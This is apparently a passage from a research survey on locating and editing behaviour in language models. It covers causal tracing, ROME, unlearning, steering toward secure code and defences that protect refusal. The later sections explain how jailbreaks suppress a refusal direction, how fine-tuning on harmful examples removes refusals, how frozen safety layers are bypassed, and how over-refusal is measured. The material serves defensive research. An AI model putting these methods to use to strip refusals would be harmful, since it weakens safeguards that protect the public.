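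Some researchers still pursue detailed understanding but doubt that it requires sparse weights. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that people can already understand most neurons in ordinary models. His evidence includes InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer once seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements, with no change to the model's size or training data.

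If Cammarata is right, developers could make models easier to inspect with changes that also help them learn, without the drawbacks of sparse weights. He calls this a working hypothesis, and an image model is limited evidence about language models. The hypothesis could still be true despite the very low rates for dense models in the single-weight study, because a neuron can have a clear overall meaning even if none of its many weights has one.

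## Locating a fact in a model's layers and editing it there

Weight-sparse training requires building a new model. To correct an existing one, a developer might look for the part responsible for a behaviour and change only that part. This assumes that knowing where a model stores something tells the developer where to change it. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on simple facts, because it is easy to check whether a model gives a new answer.

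### Causal tracing

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, predicts "Seattle". To find out where the model stores such facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations at every layer and token.
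2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at a single layer and token. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information about the fact.

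The size of the recovery is the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

If the noise lowers the probability from 90% to 1% and restoring one activation raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 39 percentage points.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At this token, MLP blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the answer to the end of the prompt.

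### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

The researchers tested this explanation by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a store that returns a value for each key. The key k\* is the list of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over different preceding texts. The value is the block's output. The researchers search for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" while changing its other predictions about the Space Needle as little as possible. They then alter W so that k\* returns v\*:

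new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by v\* − Wk\* multiplied by

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

This ratio measures how similar the two keys are. If it is 0, the edit does not affect the other subject, and if it is 0.2, the other subject receives a fifth of the change. Editing a fact about the Space Needle can therefore also affect landmarks with similar keys.

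Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 invented facts. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on both the original prompt and rephrased ones. It also shows how often the correct answer remained more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Method | Original prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
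| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only one of these methods that did well on all three measures. Its edits worked best on rephrased prompts when the researchers made them in the middle layers, where the average tracing effects were strong. The researchers took this as evidence that tracing had found the right place. But ROME edits only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris can still name it as Seattle's iconic landmark.

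### Where tracing and editing disagree

Averages can match even if tracing reveals nothing about where to edit a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two fact by fact. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They traced each fact, edited it at nine different layers, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

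rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13, although they should have been easier to edit if a fact's location mattered. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

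ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain and could make the comparison uninformative. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. There, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added about that much even when the edit used the same noisy prompts as tracing. The main result also held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations.

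One explanation is that all blocks add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 units in favour of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 20 units in favour of "Paris" would change the answer, even though layers 16 to 20 are unchanged. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and only some happen to do so. An edit has to be made where new information can override the original, which may not be where tracing finds the original when the model processes a prompt.

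Causal tracing was still useful more broadly, because it drew attention to MLP blocks and to the last token of the subject. But people who use ROME can skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which studies edits to models' moral judgements, applied ROME at the layer that a software package sets by default.

### What a successful edit proves

Researchers also often edit the part they have found, see the expected change in behaviour, and conclude that the behaviour was located there. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this conclusion can be wrong even when the experiment includes a control change.

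They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a "truthful" direction at these heads improved the model's answers much more than doing the same at 16 random heads, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

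However, the researchers had computed the directions from the same kind of activations as the probes. A head with an inaccurate probe would also tend to get a poor direction, so the random heads were at a disadvantage. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the selected one. Both did about as well as an edit that could use every head. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

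The study covers one behaviour in one model, but it affects how developers should design controls. Applying the same procedure to a random part of the model can be an unfair comparison, because the procedure may suit the selected part better. A stricter control uses the edit that works best for the random part.

### Editing the parts that look up a fact

Whether the old information is gone also matters for safety. A model that now answers "Paris" may still contain "Seattle", and someone might recover it with a different question or further training. Unlearning methods try to remove information from a trained model so that it cannot be recovered.

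Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing and similar methods tend to select the wrong parts of a model to edit. These methods measure effects on the model's output, so they favour parts that turn a stored fact into an answer. If a developer changes only those parts, the fact stays in the model and can reach the output by another route. Guo and colleagues instead changed the MLP blocks that look up the fact.

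One of their datasets listed athletes and the sports they play. They trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and selected the MLP blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those blocks, training the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while keeping other facts and its general language ability. They ran the experiment on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

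The comparison included parts chosen by causal tracing, random parts with the same number of weights, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the whole model. The MLP-only controls matter because MLP edits might last longer no matter which blocks a developer edits.

On multiple-choice questions, which the fine-tuning had not used, models with edited lookup blocks gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited with the other main methods. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so improvement on the second half suggests that the model still held the old information. Models recovered as much as 63% of that information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks.

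Probes gave a similar result. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still recover nearly every original sport in the early layers, but they recovered far fewer after edits to the lookup blocks. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had used probes to choose those blocks.

The advantage did not hold when the researchers edited every athlete in a sport at once, where most methods did about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the small groups of athletes, because in the other experiments relearning was either too easy or too hard after every kind of edit. The results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether a model gave the new answer immediately after an edit. Edits in many parts of a model can achieve that, but fewer of them seem to remove the old answer.

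### Unlearning when the location is known

Nobody knows exactly which weights store a fact that a model learned through ordinary training, so it is hard to tell whether an unlearning method has found the right ones. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing in advance which weights would store the facts. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on phone numbers, driver's licences and other personal details of 1,200 fictional people.

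The researchers divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5% of the weights eligible for the experiment. During training, text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. The researchers then tested whether unlearning methods could remove details about three groups and keep those about the other three. The details to remove were therefore in a known 15% of the eligible weights.

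Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details, but they targeted weights very imprecisely, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, the method removed the details more thoroughly and resisted those attacks better.

This is strong evidence that locating a fact accurately can help. It is less clear that developers can do so in an ordinary model, where training does not confine facts to chosen weights. Boglioni and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lee and others as evidence that targeting the weights selected by current localisation methods does not cause unlearning to succeed.

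Locating a fact exactly may not be enough if the same weights also support knowledge the developer wants to keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods, models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate had a better trade-off between forgetting the target and retaining the rest. This suggests that architecture and training affect how well a developer can remove knowledge later.

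### Repairing insecure code generation

Models that write code often introduce security flaws, which makes code security a more practical test than athletes' sports. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) reports that a model which has just written insecure code can often identify and correct the flaw when asked. On this view, models do not need to learn more about security, because the information is already present from the early layers. It has little effect until the last layer, where it competes with pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted code.

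Sandoval and others added a separate direction for each type of flaw at that layer to strengthen the security signal. According to *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* (2026), this reduced insecure code by up to 74% in tests on five models and six types of flaw. The repair is a form of steering and leaves the weights unchanged.

Other studies identify different layers. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest effect at layers 13 to 15 of 32. Sandoval lists as an open question whether the single-layer explanation holds across architectures and sizes. It is also unclear whether each type of flaw needs its own direction. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) used one direction per model to reduce several kinds of cryptographic mistake, including kinds the researchers left out when computing the direction.

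*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) compared two ways of choosing attention heads in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. One ranked heads by how accurately a probe on each head could distinguish safe from vulnerable code. The other switched off each head in turn and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. Among the 256 heads with the most accurate probes for each type of flaw, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

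Yan and Yao's own method, DuoSteer, steers towards safe code at one set of attention heads and towards correct code at another. It chooses both sets by switching heads off. The table, calculated from their results, shows changes from the original model in percentage points, averaged over five types of flaw.

| Method | Insecure code | Correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on safe, correct code | −4.6 | −13.0 |
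| Security hints in the prompt | −25.0 | −17.6 |
| Steering one whole layer | −13.0 | +1.8 |
| Steering heads chosen with probes | −8.8 | +6.0 |
| Steering heads chosen by switching them off | −20.8 | −6.1 |
| DuoSteer | −26.1 | +7.5 |

On average, hints in the prompt reduced insecure code almost as much as DuoSteer, but the code worked much less often. DuoSteer's effect varied widely by type of flaw. For code that loads untrusted data unsafely, it lowered the rate of flaws from 64.7% to zero. For code that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, it lowered the rate only from 32.9% to 30.0%, and correctness fell by 11.5 points.

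Yan and Yao chose the steering settings for these results on the test questions, which makes steering look more effective than it would be in practice. With settings chosen on separate examples, DuoSteer still improved the combined score for safety and correctness on four of the five types. Their main comparison did not include random heads, so it shows that one way of ranking heads reduced flaws more than another, but not how much better either is than choosing heads at random.

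Two other studies did change weights. *GoodVibe* (Thang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge whether code was secure, used gradients to find the neurons that most influenced the answer, and fine-tuned only those neurons on secure code. The models then produced up to 2.5 times as much secure code. This was competitive with fine-tuning the whole model, but required training over 4,700 times fewer parameters. A small set of neurons was therefore enough, but the comparison does not show whether a different small set would also have worked. If Sandoval is right that models can recognise flaws and still write them, the neurons that matter for judging code may differ from those that matter for writing it.

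In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used localisation to change the training signal. Fine-tuning for security usually relies on the final layer, but they suspected that signs of a flaw are spread over several layers and become harder to detect near the output. After probing each layer, they designed a training method that combines information from several. Across five code models, it raised the rate of secure and correct code by an average of 11.9% over strong existing methods.

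Finding the parts that look up a fact is the best-supported way to decide which weights to change in an ordinary model. Editing those parts worked better than editing random parts of the same size, and the old answers were harder to recover. But the clearest evidence concerns athletes' sports in fairly small models, and no comparable experiment has shown that the method can remove dangerous knowledge. Strong tracing effects and accurate probes are much less reliable guides to where to edit.

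## Training changes based on where refusal is found

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help stealing someone's identity. Users can get around this training with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal by changing the weights, sometimes even when the new training examples are harmless. Researchers have traced refusal to a few middle layers, to a small share of the weights, and to a direction in activation space, and each finding has led to a change in training.

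A defence can also cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill the process?", a question about a computer program.

### Holding the middle layers fixed

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers in which a model distinguishes harmful questions from ordinary ones. At every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for pairs of ordinary questions and for pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question. In the middle layers, the mixed pairs became clearly less similar than the ordinary pairs. Before safety training, the models showed no such gap, which suggested that the training had created it.

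The researchers used over-refusal to find where this group of layers began and ended. They multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a factor greater than 1 and counted how many harmless questions the model refused. If extending the range by one layer increased the refusals, that layer was probably involved in safety, because including an uninvolved layer weakened the effect. Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list the resulting ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B, 6 to 14 in Llama 2 7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3 mini.

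During fine-tuning, the developer sets the gradients for these layers' weights to zero, so that only the other layers change. Li and colleagues report that this preserved refusal much better than fine-tuning the whole model, with similar performance on the new task and less computation. Baek points out that the study tested few models, used a small private dataset of 721 items, and did not try strong and varied jailbreaks.

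A test of whether the position of the frozen layers matters should use a control that freezes seven layers elsewhere. A comparison with full fine-tuning can't show this, because freezing any seven layers leaves fewer weights free to change.

### Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere

Wei and others had already found some reason for doubt in 2024, when they identified weights critical to safety and found that protecting them did not by itself stop fine-tuning from eroding safety. Lee, Lee and colleagues have since tested layer freezing in more detail in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), using the control described above.

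Fine-tuning six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers removed almost all refusals, but the models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe trained on the original model's activations ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995 in the fine-tuned models. A classifier using only the words in the prompts scored about 0.84, so vocabulary explains part of this result, but the probe beat it in 67 of 72 comparisons.

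Probes could also make this distinction in models that had never had safety training, scoring 0.91 to 0.94 on those models and 0.95 to 0.98 on their safety-trained versions. Li and colleagues reported no gap in such models, but they measured the overall similarity of two activations, and a probe can pick out a distinction too small to change that. If models learn to recognise harmful requests largely before safety training, protecting the layers that recognise them may not protect the decision to refuse.

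Lee and colleagues therefore located refusal in another way. They copied the original model's activations at one layer into the damaged model for every token the damaged model wrote, then counted the refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful prompts, while copying at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91%. The other models had similarly sharp transitions, each at its own depth.

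The researchers then froze every layer up to about this depth and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The table shows how often the models refused harmful prompts after fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. The ranges cover up to three training runs.

| Model | Harmful examples | Original model | No freezing | Located layers frozen | Control layers frozen |
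|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The position of the frozen layers clearly mattered in the first three models. In Yi, freezing either end worked almost equally well, so the finding added little. The sixth model, OLMo 2 13B, kept refusing after 5 or 10 harmful examples without freezing, so it couldn't be used to test whether freezing helps.

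With 100 harmful examples, freezing the located layers no longer protected the models, and all six refused at most 3% of harmful prompts. Freezing the layers that Li and colleagues had published did little better. On the four models for which they gave layer ranges, refusal fell from above 92% to between 0 and 19%, and Lee and colleagues could not distinguish the published layers from a control of the same size on any of the four.

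The two papers may not have tested the same threat. Lee and colleagues state that Li and colleagues used either ordinary instructions or data with a hidden backdoor, but Baek's slides also list a test with openly harmful data. Either way, the later experiment assumes that the person fine-tuning the model wants to remove its refusals.

Freezing layers failed because the rest of the network could learn to bypass them. After the researchers froze the first 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and repeated the fine-tuning, copying the original activations at layer 15 no longer restored refusal. They had to copy them at layer 27 or 28 instead, and at layer 29 or 30 when the first 24 layers were frozen. Facts behave similarly, since an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute.

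However, freezing did make the answers less harmful, a benefit that counting only refusals would miss. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* used Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. After OLMo 2 13B was trained on 100 harmful examples, Llama Guard rated 89 to 95% of its answers unsafe without freezing, 23 to 63% with the located layers frozen, and 89 to 96% with the control layers frozen. Across all six models, the share of answers that contained no standard refusal phrase but were still safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning.

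Freezing safety-related weights can therefore help in a narrow case, when a customer's fine-tuning data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, Llama 3.1 8B still refused 74 to 92% of harmful prompts and also learned the customer's task. At 15%, it refused only 8 to 14%, so the method gives no protection against someone who can choose how much harmful data to include. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) also argues that freezing these weights inherently limits how well a model can adapt to new tasks.

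Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that a developer could apply after fine-tuning. They broke the change in the weights down into components and removed the two largest. This restored refusal to between 76 and 100% on four models, while removing two random components never raised it above 26%. But the random components were smaller, so this comparison does not show that the direction of the components mattered, rather than their size. On Llama 3.1 8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate in the first set-up, 35% after longer training, and none when the person doing the fine-tuning had planned for the repair. All of these experiments used one harmful dataset and at most 100 harmful examples, so the exact limits could differ with other data or more examples.

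### Tuning a small set of safety neurons

Whole layers contain many weights that have nothing to do with refusal, so researchers have also looked for smaller parts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix. Their definition covers attention blocks as well as MLP blocks, so it is broader than the usual one. For each neuron N and harmful query x, they measured how far a layer's output moved when they switched the neuron off:

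importance of N for x = ‖h(x) without N − h(x)‖

A neuron counted as a safety neuron if its importance exceeded a threshold on every harmful query tested. These neurons made up less than 1% of the parameters. The paper gives the share as about 0.5% in some places and 0.1% in another. Most were in the early layers. In Llama 2 7B, 77% were in attention blocks.

To check the finding, the researchers switched off the safety neurons and, for comparison, the same number of random neurons. In Llama 2 7B, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 4.2% to 87.2% with the safety neurons off, but only to 6.0% with the random neurons off. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B gave similar results. Switching off the safety neurons lowered average accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics by one to three percentage points in the three models, so these neurons mattered far more for safety than for those tasks.

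Zhao and colleagues' training method, SN-Tune, updates only these neurons. It trains the model once on each of 50 documents in which a model refuses a harmful question. The baseline is circuit breakers, an existing method that interrupts harmful activations as they form. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. MMLU is the test of general knowledge.

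| Model | Harmful answers, original | With circuit breakers | With SN-Tune | MMLU before and after SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 93.5% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 53.4%, 55.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 65.2%, 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 58.6%, 59.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 98.8% | 90.5% | 5.3% | 49.2%, 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 100.0% | 92.5% | 13.5% | 70.1%, 69.6% |
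| Mistral 7B, base | 100.0% | 87.5% | 13.8% | 68.4%, 69.2% |

The base models had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. SN-Tune took two to four minutes per model, compared with 21 to 43 minutes for circuit breakers.

These are large improvements for little training, but they do not establish that the choice of neurons caused them. The researchers used random neurons as a control only when switching neurons off, and did not train an equally large random set on the same 50 documents. That set could well have done better than expected, since the experiments on truthful attention heads showed that a random part of a model can sometimes support a change in behaviour as well as the part that a probe selects. The comparison with circuit breakers doesn't isolate the effect of neuron choice either, because the two methods differ in much more than which weights they change.

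Zhao and colleagues also report no test for over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model trained only on refusals might do this too often, and MMLU and mathematics problems are unlikely to reveal it. A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading. In another experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B's safety neurons for ten passes through the data, and both the rate of harmful answers and the model's score on general abilities fell to zero.

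The results are somewhat uncertain because harmful answers were identified by keyword search. In their own experiments, Lee and colleagues found that a search for refusal phrases disagreed with Llama Guard on about 11% of answers to harmful prompts. An error of that size could change the ranking of SN-Tune and circuit breakers on the first three models, but it could not erase the large improvement over the original models.

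### Whether tuned neurons survive later training

SN-Tune strengthens refusal but does little to protect it from later fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary mathematics problems and then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to direct requests. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 0% to 41% without SN-Tune, and to 38% when the researchers applied SN-Tune first.

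They suspected that the mathematics training had changed safety neurons that also support general abilities. To find these shared neurons, they ran the same detection method on Wikipedia text. They then used a variant called RSN-Tune to train only the remaining safety neurons, so that later fine-tuning would be less likely to disturb them.

| Before mathematics training | Llama 2 7B, harmful answers afterwards | Mistral 7B, harmful answers afterwards |
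|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 41% | 79% |
| SN-Tune | 38% | 72% |
| RSN-Tune | 26% | 41% |

RSN-Tune reduced the damage, and the models learned the mathematics about equally well in every case. However, the rate for Llama 2 7B was still far above the original 0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of safety neurons that have no other role. Wei and others' result is consistent with this explanation, because fine-tuning can weaken refusal through weights that nobody has identified as important for safety.

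Other researchers have found different neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared activations in models before and after safety training and identified about 5% of neurons as safety neurons. Copying only their activations from a safety-trained model into another model restored over 90% of the safety performance. But the safety and helpfulness neurons overlapped heavily, which could explain why safety training sometimes makes models less helpful. According to Zhao and colleagues, the share that Wei and others identified was 3% of parameters. These numbers come from different definitions, so a developer can't assume that every method will find the same safety neurons.

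Several later papers build on this approach. Zhao, Ke and Huang (2026), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, fine-tuned models to reinforce safety neurons and reduced jailbreak success more than four other defences did. *Who Transfers Safety?* addresses models that are safer in English than in less widely used languages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had found that the safety neurons of any two languages usually overlap by less than 30%. *Who Transfers Safety?* tunes the shared neurons and reports better safety in the less widely used languages than earlier methods achieved.

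*NeST* (2026) also tunes selected neurons, but it assumes that the company runs the model on its own servers, so attackers can send prompts but cannot fine-tune it. For models that customers fine-tune, *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection* (2025) repairs the weights afterwards without further training. It changed 4.67% of a Qwen model's parameters and brought its harmfulness score close to the lowest possible value, and the model kept most of what it had learned.

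### Training with the refusal signal removed

The best-known finding about refusal concerns a direction in a model's activations, not a set of weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) computed this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing the direction stopped models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so it was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

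A safeguard that depends on one direction is fragile, and Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that jailbreaks exploit this. They applied four kinds of jailbreak to harmful requests and measured how successful ones changed a model's activations. In every case, the change pointed largely away from the refusal direction and aligned far less with a random direction. When they held the refusal signal at its normal level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working, which is important evidence that the change in activations was not just a side effect.

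Their training method, ReFAT, removes the refusal signal while the model learns to refuse. For a harmful request, the model's activations lose this signal half of the time. Leaving out the averaging over examples, the loss is:

L = −½ log P(refusal, signal removed) − ½ log P(refusal, signal intact) − log P(helpful answer to a harmless request)

In an invented example, a model refuses when its evidence of harm adds up to at least 5, and a request produces 6 units along the refusal direction and 1 from other features. A jailbreak that removes the 6 leaves only 1, so the model answers. ReFAT removes the same evidence during training, and the loss stays high until the other features supply enough on their own. The model could therefore become less dependent on one direction.

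Because fine-tuning can move the direction, the researchers recalculated it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They trained each model on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary conversations and 150 harmless requests that sound risky. After training, the model runs without any edits to its activations.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* includes two baselines. Ordinary refusal training uses the same data but never removes the refusal direction during training. Continuous adversarial training searches for the change to the input embeddings that most encourages a harmful answer. The second column of numbers below gives the share of harmful answers when the researchers removed the refusal direction from the finished model.

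| Model and training | Harmful answers, average of four jailbreaks | Harmful answers, direction removed | Risky-sounding harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 16.6% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Refusal training | 16.5% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 9.2% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| ReFAT | 7.8% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 70.9% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
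| Refusal training | 41.6% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 27.0% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 18.4% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 34.8% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Refusal training | 26.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 12.0% | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| ReFAT | 9.2% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

ReFAT had the lowest average rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks on all three models. It caused little or no extra over-refusal compared with ordinary refusal training, and MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 points from the original. Both methods used the same data, so the comparison shows that removing the signal made a difference. But without a jailbreak, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to harmful requests more often after ReFAT (7.6%) than after refusal training (4.9%).

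It is less clear how much the refusal direction itself contributed. Yu and colleagues used random directions in their analysis of jailbreaks, and showed that the refusal direction from late layers weakened refusal more than nearly all of 99 random directions. But they did not train a model with a random direction removed, which would show whether any steady disturbance of the activations makes refusal more robust.

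On Llama 3 8B, the four jailbreaks succeeded an average of 9.0% of the time after latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful disturbances in the residual stream, and 7.8% after ReFAT. A developer could therefore get much of the protection without knowing about the refusal direction. Knowing the direction mainly saved computing power. ReFAT needed 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training step, while latent and continuous adversarial training each needed 11 of both. Knowing the direction may also have improved protection on Mistral 7B, where the jailbreaks' average success rate was 18.4% with ReFAT and 27.0% with continuous adversarial training.

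ReFAT's large advantage when the refusal direction is removed deserves less weight, because ReFAT trains a model on almost exactly that test. The researchers tried 16 combinations of settings for ReFAT on a small set of examples, but mostly used default settings for the other methods. This could have favoured ReFAT, although they found that changing the defaults often made the other methods worse.

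Some jailbreaks still worked, particularly those that led the model into a language or style unlike that of the instructions used to calculate the direction. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating it from more varied text. They did not test whether ReFAT survives harmful fine-tuning, which defeated layer freezing.

### Spreading refusal over more directions

Later work has changed how and when training removes the direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) compared one fixed direction with a separate direction for each layer and with ReFAT's recalculated direction. When training also included examples in which a harmful answer had already begun, the fixed direction gave the best balance between robustness and general ability on Llama 3 8B. Removing the direction too rarely left the model vulnerable, while removing it too often made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The comparison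 didn't include a direction unrelated to refusal.

A model trained with one direction removed might come to depend on another. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes repeating the process. In each round, the developer finds the model's current refusal mechanism, disables it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them. In principle, each round adds a backup, so the model can still refuse if one mechanism fails. Repeated removal could damage ordinary behaviour or teach the model to refuse everything, so the training also rewards helpful answers to harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous.

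There may be a simpler way to achieve this. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examined why refusal depends on so few directions in the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 1B. The training data appeared to be part of the cause. Refusals often begin with the same few words, so examples about very different harms change the weights in similar ways when the model learns the first word of its answer.

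Labunets measured this with stable rank, which estimates how many directions a set of changes really uses. If σ₁ is the size of the largest component of a matrix of changes, and σ₂, σ₃ and so on are the sizes of the others, then:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Four components of equal size give a stable rank of 4. If one component has size 10 and the other three have size 1, the stable rank is 1.03, because nearly all the change lies along one direction. Training on refusals with more varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to remove by ablating a direction.

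This fits an explanation based on token positions rather than layers or neurons. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, and that this shortcut helps to explain several kinds of jailbreak as well as the damage from fine-tuning. On this view, a single refusal direction may partly result from how developers write their training examples. They could then use the finding to write better examples, without calculating or removing the direction during training. So far, Labunets's evidence for this comes from one small model and from attacks that remove directions, so it is unclear whether varied openings would also help against harmful fine-tuning.

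## Gradient routing and capabilities that can be removed

To edit a fact or protect refusal, developers first have to find the responsible part of a trained model, and current methods often identify the wrong part. Gradient routing avoids this search because the developer chooses the location before training. The developer sets aside a block of the network and lets certain examples, such as text about viruses, update only that block. If the capability those examples teach forms there, the developer can later remove it by switching the block off.

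### Choosing the location in advance

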